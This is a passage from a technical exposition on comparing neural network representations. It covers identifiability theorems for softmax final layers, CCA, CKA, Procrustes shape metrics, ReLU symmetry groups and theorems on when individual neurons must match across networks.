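Absorption shows that an invertible linear map can leave the output unchanged, but two networks with the same outputs might still differ in some more complicated way. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for many networks with the same outputs, the final-layer representations differ by at most an invertible linear map. Theorems like this are called identifiability theorems because they show how far a network's outputs determine its representation.

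The theorem covers networks that assign probabilities to a set of labels. For an image classifier, the labels are its classes. For a language model, they are the tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, that might come next. Let the row vector f(x) hold the final layer's p activations on input x, and let the column vector u(y) hold the output weights for label y. The network gives each label a score, f(x)u(y), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

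P(y | x) = exp(f(x)u(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)u(y′))

The sum runs over all labels y′, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now choose a reference label y₀ and divide the probability of y by the probability of y₀. Both have the same sum underneath, so it cancels. Taking logarithms leaves

log P(y | x) − log P(y₀ | x) = f(x)(u(y) − u(y₀))

Suppose that a second network, with final activations g(x) and output weights v(y), gives every label the same probability as the first on every input. Then its log-ratios are the same too:

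f(x)(u(y) − u(y₀)) = g(x)(v(y) − v(y₀))

This is one equation for each label. Choose p labels other than y₀, and make the differences u(y) − u(y₀) the columns of a square matrix U. Do the same with the second network's differences to get V. The p equations then become

f(x)U = g(x)V for every input x.

If U and V are invertible, multiplying both sides by V⁻¹ gives

f(x)A = g(x), where A = UV⁻¹.

The matrix A contains only output weights, so it is the same for every input. It is the labelled isomorphism that makes the two representations linearly equivalent.

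The proof relies on the log-ratios, which give each input p numbers that must be the same for both networks. Each final layer is a linear transformation of those numbers. The proof assumes nothing about the earlier layers, so the networks can have completely different designs as long as their final layers have the same number of neurons. Lee and Kondor show that if each label's score includes a constant, the two layers may also differ by a constant offset. Centring the data removes this offset.

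Roeder and colleagues list the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT among the networks with this form of output. Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as vectors, doesn't have it, because it applies a further nonlinear function to the scores.

### Enough labels

The proof needs U and V to be invertible, so the p differences between output weights must be linearly independent. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which only one of the networks has to meet it, provided that its activations also span all p dimensions. Its activations on some set of p inputs are then independent and can be stacked into an invertible matrix F. Stacking the second network's activations on the same inputs into G gives FU = GV. Since F and U are invertible,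 V must be too.

A classifier with too few labels doesn't meet the diversity condition. Suppose a network has one neuron for cars and one for night, but its outputs depend only on the car neuron. Its only labels are "car" and "cat", so it has one log-ratio for two neurons. A second network could keep the car neuron and replace the night neuron with one that fires only for cars at night. The outputs would stay the same, but no linear map would turn the first representation into the second, because "car at night" isn't a weighted sum of "car" and "night".

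In general, a final layer of p neurons needs at least p + 1 labels to meet the condition. A classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 can therefore meet it only if its final layer has nine neurons or fewer. Language models have far more labels than they need. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 neurons in its final layer and about 50,000 tokens as labels. A model with a large vocabulary could still fail if all the differences lay in a space of fewer than p dimensions, but Roeder and colleagues point out that random initial weights have zero probability of producing this.

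### Canonical correlation analysis

Trained networks never have exactly equal outputs, so testing the theorem on them requires measuring how close two representations are to being linearly equivalent. Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. CCA finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that have the highest correlation across the inputs. It then repeats this, requiring each new pair of weighted sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until one of the layers has no dimensions left. The similarity score is the average of these correlations.

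Applying an invertible linear map A to X doesn't change the CCA score, because the weighted sums of the columns of XA are the same as those of the columns of X. Every correlation is 1 if the centred columns of X and Y span the same space, and every correlation is 0 for the two pentagons. CCA therefore measures how closely the two spans match, rather than only testing whether they are equal.

CCA also avoids one of the problems with R². In the earlier example, R² was 0.99 even though the map predicted the neuron for cars by day badly, because the car detector had large activations. CCA gives correlations of 1 and 0.71, which average 0.85. Reducing the car detector's activations from 20 to 2 wouldn't change these numbers.

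Because CCA ignores size, it gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones, even though most of a layer's variance tends to lie in a few directions. In Cain's digit network, the variance along different directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6. Roeder and colleagues warn that noise in the low-variance directions can produce spuriously high correlations. A variant called SVCCA addresses this by keeping only the directions with the most variance before running CCA. But it gives up some of the invariance that made CCA suit this view, because an invertible linear map can stretch a low-variance direction until it has the most variance, and so change which directions SVCCA keeps.

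### The experiments of 2020

Roeder and colleagues began with a task that satisfied all the theorem's assumptions. The inputs were points in a plane, and each point's direction from the centre determined which of 18 classes it belonged to. The final layer had two neurons, so 18 classes were plenty. The researchers took the labels from another network of the same design so that a network could fit the task perfectly. They then trained two networks from different random weights. After about 4,000 training steps, the average correlation between the final layers had reached its maximum, and a linear map aligned them apart from small errors from training.

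In the second experiment, networks saw a patch from the top half of a CIFAR-10 image and had to pick out the patch from the bottom half of the same image among patches from other images. The final representations had 64 dimensions. Their linear similarity rose during training, and it was higher for networks with more training data and for those with wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 neurons.

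In their last experiment, Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. They ran roughly 2,000 sentences through each model and applied SVCCA to every pair of models, keeping between 16 and 768 directions. Across models, the last layers were much more alike than the three earlier layers they also compared, as one would expect from the theorem. But the models didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because their final layers had different widths and they didn't assign the same probabilities.

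### Final layers of different widths

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to final layers with different numbers of neurons and dropped the diversity condition. They compared only the part of each layer that affects the output. A model's log-ratios can be arranged in a table with one row for each input and one column for each label. The rank of this table is the number of dimensions that the output uses, which they call the model's effective complexity. Since the table depends only on the outputs, two models with the same outputs have the same effective complexity, even if one has a much wider final layer.

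Marconato and colleagues proved that two models assign the same probabilities exactly when invertible linear maps relate the parts of their activations and output weights that lie in those dimensions. The parts outside those dimensions can differ in any way, like the night neuron in the car-and-cat classifier.

This determines which linear patterns the models must share. Suppose a linear probe on one model's activations for a text gives the probability that the model would answer "yes" if asked whether the text is in English. If the probe depends only on the dimensions that affect the output, every model with the same outputs has such a probe. Parallel directions are less certain to be shared. In many language models, the step from the vector for "easy" to that for "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". The theorem guarantees that these steps are also parallel in other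 models with the same outputs, but only within the dimensions that affect the output.

Yet researchers often see such parallels when they plot a layer's directions of greatest variance, without removing anything first. Marconato and colleagues point out that large distortions in the unused dimensions would have hidden these parallels. The distortions must therefore be small in practice, but equal outputs alone don't explain why. Perhaps the diversity condition holds in these models, or the training method tends to produce small distortions.

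Whether training leads to matching representations is a separate question. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies a setting in which hidden factors determine the probability of each label through a softmax. If the final layer has at least as many neurons as there are independent factors that matter, every network that fits the data as well as possible computes a linear function of the factors, apart from anything its readout ignores. The representations of two such networks are therefore related by a linear map in the dimensions that their readouts use.

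With too few neurons, the best network is generally a nonlinear function of the factors, and this argument for a match no longer works. In simulations with eight factors, nonlinear networks fitted the data better than linear ones when the layer had two, four or six neurons, and both fitted almost perfectly when it had eight or ten. It is unclear how this applies to language. Marconato and colleagues caution that perhaps no finite number of neurons can reproduce the true probabilities of text exactly.

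### Earlier layers, unequal outputs and noise

The theorem requires a layer to reach the softmax through weighted sums alone, so it applies only to the final layer. Suppose one network places the numbers 0 to 4 on the first pentagon and another places them on the second. The first network could double the angle in its next few layers and be identical to the second from there on. The two networks would then give equal outputs, but a linear map between the pentagons would explain none of the variance. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that earlier layers match approximately, but the match is close only if the later layers barely stretch or shrink distances.

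The theorem also assumes that the two networks assign exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues showed that networks with nearly equal probabilities can have very different representations, although *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a guarantee of similarity based on the distance between the networks' scores.

Matching representations also don't imply matching outputs, because two networks can weight the same signals differently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this in networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. They found that how well a linear map predicted one hidden layer from another depended mainly on whether the layers carried information irrelevant to the task, and less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

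Braun and colleagues also showed that absorbing a map can make a network more sensitive to noise in its weights. The damage from random errors in the readout weights is proportional to the sum of the squared hidden activations, and the damage from errors in the first layer's weights is proportional to the sum of the squared readout weights. Noise in the inputs has the same effect as before, because it passes through the product of the two weight matrices, which the map doesn't change.

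Suppose the car and night neurons belong to such a network, and its readout recovers both signals from the four photographs. Shearing the layer raises the sum of squared activations from 10 to 40. The readout then has to undo the shear, which raises the sum of its squared weights from 2 to 11. The sheared network gives the same outputs if every weight is exact, but small errors in the weights do four or five times as much damage.

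In these networks, the solutions most robust to noise in the weights all have the same hidden layer up to a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues suggest that training may favour such solutions, for instance when it penalises large weights. The hidden layers of networks trained that way could differ much less than the absorption argument allows. They would have the same distances between inputs, as well as the same linear readouts.

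## The view that distances and scale must match

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues argued that comparisons of representations should ignore rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale, but no other invertible linear maps. Two representations then count as the same only if all the distances between inputs match, apart from one overall scale factor. By this standard, the sheared photographs of cars and cats have a different representation from the originals.

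### Any triangle can become any other

Part of their case is their theorem, mentioned earlier, about comparisons with too few inputs. Suppose X and Y are activation matrices with n inputs and p ≥ n neurons, and both have rank n, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the other rows. Let s be any similarity score with s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z) for every invertible A. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

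To prove this, add p − n rows to X so that all the rows of the enlarged matrix X′ are still independent. X′ is square, so it is invertible. Do the same with Y to get Y′, and let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This A is invertible, and X′A = Y′. The top n rows of that equation are XA = Y, so

s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Taking Z to be Y gives s(X, Y) = s(Y, Y), which means that X matches Y as well as Y matches itself.

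Here is an example with three inputs and three neurons.

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Wolf | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 10) |
| Teapot | (0, 0, 10) | (1, 1, 0) |

In network 1, the dog and the wolf are 1 apart and the teapot is about 10 from both. In network 2, the dog is next to the teapot and the wolf is far away. But the invertible matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 10) and (0.1, 0.1, 0) maps one set of positions exactly onto the other, so CCA gives a perfect score. The three inputs form a triangle, and a linear map with a constant offset can turn any triangle into any other.

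In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared brain scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs. They left out two variants of CCA because the scans had so many measurement points relative to the number of photographs that the scores came out too high.

However, the theorem is about samples, not representations. A matrix that fits three inputs will usually fail on the next hundred, so someone who holds the linear view can accept the theorem and ask for more inputs. Comparing distances needs only three inputs to tell these two networks apart, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the usual estimate of CKA is also inflated on small samples.

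### Scale affects what a network learns

The main argument for the linear view was that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues reply that such a map still affects training. If a layer is stretched and the next layer's weights compensate, the network's outputs stay the same, but it will generally learn differently from then on.

This is easiest to see with a linear readout. Let H be the layer's activation matrix, w the readout weights and e the column of errors, one for each input. To reduce the squared error, a step of gradient descent changes w by −ηHᵀe, where η is the learning rate and Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns exchanged. The outputs therefore change by

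−ηHHᵀe.

Now replace H with HA and w with A⁻¹w. The outputs and errors are the same as before, but the next step changes the outputs by

−ηHAAᵀHᵀe.

If A is orthogonal, AAᵀ is the identity matrix and the two steps are equal. If A multiplies every activation by the same number c, AAᵀ is c² times the identity, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate. Other maps generally change the course of training. So the maps that leave training unchanged, apart from the learning rate, are the ones that Kornblith and colleagues think should not affect a comparison.

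The effect can be large. Suppose the readout has to learn one signal from a car neuron and another from a night neuron, and the neurons are uncorrelated. If the car neuron's activations are ten times as large, each training step removes 100 times as large a fraction of the car error as of the night error. If the learning rate halves the car error at each step, 0.1% of the car error and 95% of the night error remain after ten steps. Both errors would eventually vanish, so the difference matters here only if training stops early. Kornblith and colleagues note that scale also affects the final result when a network has more weights than the data can determine.

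None of this changes what a network computes after training. But researchers often train something new on top of a finished network, such as a probe or a new final layer, and then the scale of the network's activations matters again.

Kornblith and colleagues also argued that scale carries information. In networks trained from different random weights, the directions with the most variance look similar, and so do the distances between inputs, which depend mostly on those directions. Distances between activations are also useful in practice, since style transfer relies on them to redraw a photograph in the style of a painting. A comparison that ignores scale can't distinguish two networks that share only their high-variance directions from two that share only their low-variance ones.

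### Centered kernel alignment

Linear CKA compares distances without fitting a map. For each network, it builds a table whose entry for inputs i and j is the dot product of their activation vectors. If X and Y are the centred activation matrices, the tables are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The squared distance between inputs i and j in the first network is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, so the table determines every distance.

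CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs. CKA is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. The numerator also equals the sum of the squared dot products between the columns of X and the columns of Y, so CKA is 0 if no neuron of X correlates with any neuron of Y.

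Rotating or reflecting X by an orthogonal matrix Q leaves its table unchanged, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Uniform scaling multiplies every entry in the table by the same number, which cancels out of the cosine. Other linear maps can change CKA a great deal.

The four photographs show how much. Let u be a car signal, with the value ½ for cars and −½ for cats, and let v be a night signal, with ½ by night and −½ by day. These two columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and their dot product is 0. Consider two layers:

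X = [10u, v] and Y = [u, 10v]

Dividing the first neuron of X by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 gives Y exactly. The linear fit has an R² of 1, and both CCA correlations are 1.

The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared dot products between the columns of one matrix and the columns of the other. The dot product of 10u and u is 10, as is that of v and 10v, and the other two pairs give 0, so the numerator is 10² + 10² = 200. The denominator is √(100² + 1²) × √(1² + 100²) = 10,001. CKA is therefore 200/10,001, or about 0.02.

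A linear probe can detect cars equally well in both layers. But in X the cat by day is 1 away from the cat by night and 10 away from the car by day, and in Y these distances are swapped. A search for the photograph most like the cat by day would therefore return the cat by night in X and the car by day in Y.

CKA can also miss differences. Suppose a third layer is Z = [10u, w], where w is uncorrelated with both u and v. Z lacks the night signal, but CKA between X and Z is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. CCA gives correlations of 1 and 0. Kornblith and colleagues describe CKA as resembling a version of CCA that weights each direction by its variance, so large signals can hide small ones. In one of their comparisons, two image classifiers shared only about ten dimensions of a 64-neuron layer, the same as the number of classes.

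### Finding the matching layer

To test different measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. This was true 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with R² from a least-squares fit, and only 1.4% or 10.6% with CCA, depending on whether they averaged the correlations or their squares.

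CCA did much better on networks that translate English into German. It found the matching layer 85% to 95% of the time, depending on where in each layer the activations came from, compared with 74% to 96% for linear CKA. The layers of these networks all had the same width, while those of the image classifiers varied. Wide layers match more closely by chance, so CCA's failure on the image classifiers may have had more to do with width than with scale.

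The translation networks did provide some evidence for the importance of scale. They alternate between layers that combine information from different words and layers that process each word separately. At one point in the computation, the two types of layer differ in the scale of their features. This difference was consistent across networks. CKA detected it, but CCA can't because such rescaling doesn't affect its result.

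### Turning similarity into distance

Researchers who compare thousands of networks often want to sort them into clusters. This works best with a proper distance, which obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Dissimilarities computed from similarity scores often break this rule. Suppose the similarity of two networks is the cosine of an angle, and their dissimilarity is 1 minus that cosine. If A and C are each 45 degrees from B and 90 degrees from each other, the dissimilarity is 0.29 between A and B, 0.29 between B and C, and 1 between A and C, which is more than the other two combined.

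Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, showed how to build distances that avoid this. They choose a set of maps and look for the one that brings Y closest to X:

d(X, Y) = the smallest value of ‖X − YT‖ over all maps T in the set

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The set must be a group, meaning it contains the map that changes nothing, the inverse of each of its maps, and the result of applying any two of its maps in a row. Every map in it must also preserve distances.

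These conditions guarantee the triangle inequality. Let T be the map that brings Y closest to X, and S the map that brings Z closest to Y. Applying S and then T is one way to align Z with X, though perhaps not the best, so

d(X, Z) ≤ ‖X − ZST‖ ≤ ‖X − YT‖ + ‖YT − ZST‖.

Because T preserves distances, the last term equals ‖Y − ZS‖. The right-hand side is therefore d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z).

If the group contains all rotations and reflections, the result is the Procrustes distance. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) explains that this distance depends on overall scale. An alternative that uses the angle between the aligned matrices does not. For the layers [10u, v] and [u, 10v], that angle is about 79 degrees out of a possible 90.

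The same method works for other views. Restricting the group to reorderings of neurons gives a distance for the view that individual neurons must match. Whitening both layers first gives a distance that ignores all invertible linear maps, so [10u, v] and [u, 10v] are zero degrees apart. Shape metrics therefore make comparisons within each view more consistent, but they don't help in choosing among the views.

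Williams and colleagues found that 1 minus an average correlation violates the triangle inequality in practice. When they used it to compare image classifiers by their first layers, about 10% of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs were involved in violations. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of 1,128 pairs were. Using the angle instead of the correlation removes the violations.

### The same outputs with different distances

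The obvious objection to the distance view is that distances can change while the network still computes the same function. Like the cosines that Cain criticised, they depend on a layer's coordinates, and the next layer can undo a change in those coordinates. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) measures this effect in ResNet-152, a large image classifier. Changing a layer's coordinates without changing the network's function raised the Procrustes distance from zero to about 30% of its maximum, on average.

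Copying neurons has a similar effect. A network can contain two copies of a neuron, each with half the original's outgoing weights, and compute the same function as before. Suppose one layer has 100 copies of the car neuron u and one night neuron v, while another has one copy of u and 100 of v. Linear probes can recover exactly the same signals from both. But 100 copies of u contribute as much to the table of dot products as a single neuron with activations 10u, so the CKA between the two layers is again about 0.02.

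Braun and colleagues showed how much the hidden layer can vary without increasing the error. They worked out every setting of the weights that achieves the lowest possible error in their linear networks with one hidden layer. In one task, the network received a random code for each item and had to output the item's place in a hierarchy of categories. One of the best solutions arranged the items in its hidden layer in the shape of an elephant, so which items were close together had nothing to do with the hierarchy.

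They then let the weights drift randomly among solutions that compute the same function. The correlation between the networks' similarity tables fluctuated unpredictably, and a linear decoder trained on the hidden layer at the start quickly became inaccurate.

Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights ruled out such solutions, but requiring it to do well on new data or tolerate noisy inputs did not. The solutions most robust to weight noise all have the same hidden layer up to a rotation or reflection. In the hierarchy task, their similarity table reflects the hierarchy, with items in nearby categories closer together.

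This gives the distance view a reply to the objection, since networks with the same outputs but different distances may differ in how well they withstand noise. But Braun and colleagues also found that the solutions with the smallest weights have their own unique similarity table, which is usually different because it mixes the hierarchy with similarities among the input codes. Two networks can therefore compute the same function, each be the best by a reasonable standard, and still have different distances.

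Braun and colleagues got similar results with a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its classifications on the training set. They also took networks trained from eight random starting points and rescaled neurons, copied them, or added neurons with no outgoing weights. Each change left the outputs the same but made accuracy fall faster when the researchers added noise to the weights. Copying had the smallest effect because the noise in different copies partly averages out.

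Difficult tasks may also leave networks less freedom. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, study networks that solve a hard task with no more neurons than they need. They prove that if linear maps relate two such networks exactly at two adjacent layers, the individual neurons must match as well, and they conclude that the choice of comparison matters little for hard tasks. Scale is an exception when neurons replace negative numbers with zero. The theorem then allows each neuron its own scale factor, so it doesn't rule out pairs like [10u, v] and [u, 10v]. For softplus, a smooth alternative to that function, every scale factor must be 1.

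### Telling model families apart

Wu and colleagues tested similarity measures on 35 vision models, all trained on the same collection of photographs. They grouped the models into families by design and by whether training used human-written labels. For each measure, they calculated d′, the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. A higher d′ means the measure separates the families more clearly.

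| Measure | What it compares | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Tables of dissimilarities between inputs | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Tables of dot products between inputs | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Individual neurons, even if the layers differ in width | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Activations after the best rotation or reflection | 2.96 |
| Least-squares fit | Activations after the best linear map | 2.09 |
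| Projection-weighted CCA | Correlated directions, with more weight on those that matter most in the data | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Correlated directions, after dropping those with little variance | 1.02 |

Measures that allow any linear map did worst, and they were also worse at telling apart areas of the visual cortex in scans of four people. But a measure gets a high d′ by finding differences, so a measure of linear content should get a low one if all 35 models have much the same linear content. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the low scores reflect something the models share or a weakness of the measures. The kind of map allowed doesn't fully explain the scores either, since CKA and Procrustes both ignore rotations but differ by almost a full point.

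The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice among distance-based measures. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) compared 27 representations of speech by how well their distances between vowels matched the vowels' actual acoustics. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 almost identically, although they agreed less once the researchers removed the untrained networks and other controls. On average, pretrained models beat simple acoustic features by about 0.05 on RSA's scale, but estimates of this lead from two random sets of five English vowels differed by 0.146 on average. The researchers didn't test any measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps.

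### Who is reading the representation?

Almudévar and Ortega offer a way to understand the disagreement between the linear and distance views through usable information, which is how much a representation helps to predict something when the predictor must come from a limited family. A layer may encode a fact in a form that no linear predictor can use, in which case it has no usable information about that fact for the linear family.

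Similarly, each kind of comparison assumes a certain kind of reader. One can measure how similar two layers are for a given reader by fitting the best map that reader can apply in each direction and taking the lower R². This similarity is never lower for a more capable reader, because that reader can also apply all the simpler maps.

Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. For fully connected networks, they compared standard similarity measures with the R² of a fit between layers that allows rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, but not stretching one direction more than another. This R² accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA, 91% in RSA and only 65% in SVCCA. CKA therefore gives roughly the same answer as this fit. They didn't study language models or other transformers.

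They also connected the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. When the fit between two layers was nearly perfect, the combined network almost always kept more than 95% of the accuracy. But many combined networks with a poor fit did too, because layers can differ in ways that don't matter for the task.

The case for the distance view thus depends on whether the relevant readers are limited in how much they can amplify a weak signal. A next layer with freely adjustable weights has no such limit, so it can amplify a weak night signal to match a strong car signal. A search for the most similar photograph can't amplify anything, and a probe that stops training early or is trained with a penalty on large weights can amplify signals only to a limited extent. For the search and the probe, [10u, v] and [u, 10v] are different representations.

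All of them can cope with a rotation, though. The nonlinear function inside a layer can't, because it acts on each neuron separately.

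## The view that individual neurons must match

Nonlinear functions therefore make the directions of single neurons special, and researchers call these directions privileged axes. On this view, two representations are the same only if each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other, though the neurons can be in any order. The rotated photographs of cars and cats then have a different representation from the originals, even though every distance is the same.

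### Rotating before a nonlinear function

A neuron's preactivation is the weighted sum of its inputs, plus an offset, that goes into its nonlinear function. One common nonlinear function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces negative numbers with zero.

Here are two networks with two neurons each. Network 2 has the same preactivations as network 1, rotated by 45 degrees.

| Input | Network 1 before ReLU | Network 1 after ReLU | Network 2 before ReLU | Network 2 after ReLU |
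|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| North | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| West | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0, 0) |
| South | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0) |

Before ReLU, a rotation relates the two networks exactly. After ReLU, no linear map turns network 2's activations into network 1's, even with a constant offset. Both networks represent West as (0, 0), so the offset must be zero. South is (0.71, 0) in network 2 and (0, 0) in network 1, so the map must give zero weight to network 2's first neuron. But only that neuron distinguishes East from North, which network 1 places at different points. The best linear map has an R² of 0.67.

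Reordering the neurons doesn't cause this problem, because ReLU is applied to every neuron in the same way. Multiplying a preactivation by a positive number doesn't cause it either, since ReLU(3z) = 3 × ReLU(z), for example. Multiplying by a negative number does, because ReLU(−z) is zero wherever ReLU(z) is positive.

### The symmetries of nonlinear functions

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear maps can pass through a nonlinear function in this way. For a function σ, they are the invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

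σ(zA) = σ(z)B for every row of preactivations z.

The next layer's weights can then absorb B. The matrices A form a group, which depends on the function.

| Nonlinear function | Maps that can pass through it |
|---|---|
| None | All invertible linear maps |
| ReLU, or leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| Sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | Reordering |
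| Bell curve | Reordering and changes of sign |
| A fixed power, such as the cube | Reordering and rescaling by any non-zero number |

For ReLU, a short argument shows that nothing else is possible. Let aⱼ be row j of A. If z is −1 for neuron j and 0 for the others, then σ(z) is zero, so σ(−aⱼ) must be zero too, and aⱼ has no negative entries. If z is +1 for neuron j and 0 for the others, the equation gives σ(aⱼ) as row j of B, so row j of B is aⱼ itself. Now let z be +1 for neuron j and −1 for neuron k. ReLU removes the −1, so the equation becomes

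σ(aⱼ − aₖ) = aⱼ.

This fails if aⱼ and aₖ are both positive in the same column, because the subtraction would make that entry smaller. So each column of A has only one non-zero entry, and A can only reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive numbers.

To test this, Godfrey and colleagues trained a small image classifier and applied either a random map from the ReLU group or a random rotation to one layer's preactivations. They then froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest. The classifier lost much less accuracy after a map from the ReLU group than after a rotation.

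### Isomorphisms of whole networks

Armenta and Jodoin (2020), in *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks*, define isomorphism for a whole network at once. They treat the network as a graph with a one-dimensional vector space at each neuron. Each connection multiplies by a weight. An isomorphism assigns a non-zero factor τ to every hidden neuron and changes the network in two ways:

- The weight from neuron a to neuron b is multiplied by τ_b/τ_a, where input and output neurons have a factor of 1.
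- The nonlinear function f of neuron b becomes g(t) = τ_b f(t/τ_b).

Suppose a neuron in the first hidden layer has a factor of 5. Its incoming weights and its preactivation become five times as large. The new activation function divides by 5, applies the old one and multiplies by 5, so the activation is also five times as large. The outgoing weights are a fifth as large, which cancels the increase. The same reasoning applies at every later layer, so isomorphic networks compute the same function.

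With ReLU and a positive factor, g is the same as f, which gives the familiar rescaling of neurons. A factor of −1 turns ReLU into a function that keeps negative numbers and replaces positive ones with zero. Two networks can therefore be isomorphic even if they use different nonlinear functions.

The converse of the theorem is false. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can be anything without affecting the output, and two networks that differ only in those incoming weights needn't be isomorphic.

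Leblanc, Rasolomanana and Armenta (2024), in *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough*, argue that any claim about a network based on its hidden activations should hold for every isomorphic network. CCA meets this requirement because rescaling neurons is an invertible linear map, but distances between inputs' hidden activations do not. Leblanc and colleagues instead use a single matrix to describe how a network processes an input. For that input, they replace each neuron's nonlinear function with multiplication by the ratio of its activation to its preactivation. This turns the network into a series of matrices whose product is the same for all isomorphic networks.

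These definitions don't settle whether neurons have to match. Armenta and Jodoin's isomorphisms exclude rotations because they treat each neuron as a separate one-dimensional space, and the only invertible linear maps of such a space are multiplications by a non-zero number. A better argument for the neuron view would start with a comparison that doesn't mention neurons and show that they match anyway.

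### Why linear maps at two layers force neurons to match

Yamins and Nayebi's theorem about linear maps at two adjacent layers is such an argument. At each layer, the map takes network A's preactivations exactly onto network B's, keeps distinct points distinct, and may include an offset.

Their theorem covers only what they call used axes. A ReLU neuron is used if its preactivation crosses zero as the input varies, at least one of its outgoing weights is non-zero, and it switches on at a different boundary from the other neurons in its layer. A neuron that is always on doesn't count, because it just passes on its preactivation, which the next layer could get from a linear map. Each used neuron in A's earlier layer then has its own partner in B, and the partner's preactivation is a fixed non-zero multiple of that neuron's.

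The 45-degree example shows why. If we plot one of the next layer's preactivations above the plane of network 1's two preactivations, z₁ and z₂, we get a surface made of flat pieces that meet in creases, where a neuron switches on or off. Network 1's creases lie along the axes, where z₁ = 0 or z₂ = 0. Network 2's neurons switch where z₁ = z₂ or z₁ = −z₂, so its creases lie along the diagonals.

If a linear map related the two networks at the next layer as well, it would turn one set of surfaces into the other. But a linear map can't add a crease, and it can't remove one without merging points. The creases would therefore have to be in the same places in both networks, but they are in different places.

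With more neurons, each crease is where z_j for some neuron j in A and the preactivation of some neuron in B are both zero. B's preactivation is a linear function of A's preactivations, plus an offset. Since it is zero in the same place as z_j, it must be a multiple of z_j.

Softplus has no creases, but each softplus neuron bends the surface most sharply near its own boundary. The sharpness of the bend depends on the scale of the preactivation, so softplus partners must have the same scale. The definition of a used axis also has to exclude opposite pairs of neurons. Their bends can cancel and leave only a linear signal, because softplus(t) − softplus(−t) = t.

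The share of neurons guaranteed to match depends on how hard the task is. Let m be the fewest neurons a network of this design must use in the layer to reach a given level of performance. If the layer has d neurons, at least m/d of them match. For example, if a task requires using 700 neurons in a layer of 1,000, at least 70% match.

### Working backwards from the last layer

Yamins and Nayebi's second theorem needs a linear map only at the last layer compared, but it requires more of the networks. Write gⱼ(x) for the preactivation of neuron j in the layer before, on input x. The last layer's preactivations are weighted sums of that layer's activations, so an exact linear map between the two networks gives an equation of the form

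b + v₁σ(g₁(x)) + v₂σ(g₂(x)) + … = b′ + v′₁σ(g′₁(x)) + v′₂σ(g′₂(x)) + …

Both sides are the same function of the input. The theorem assumes that each layer is minimal, which for ReLU means that every neuron creates a crease that no other neuron in its layer shares. Every crease on the left must then appear on the right, which pairs the neurons up. If the preactivations in each pair are equal up to a positive factor, the two networks match at this earlier layer. The same argument then applies to each preceding layer in turn, a process Yamins and Nayebi call zippering.

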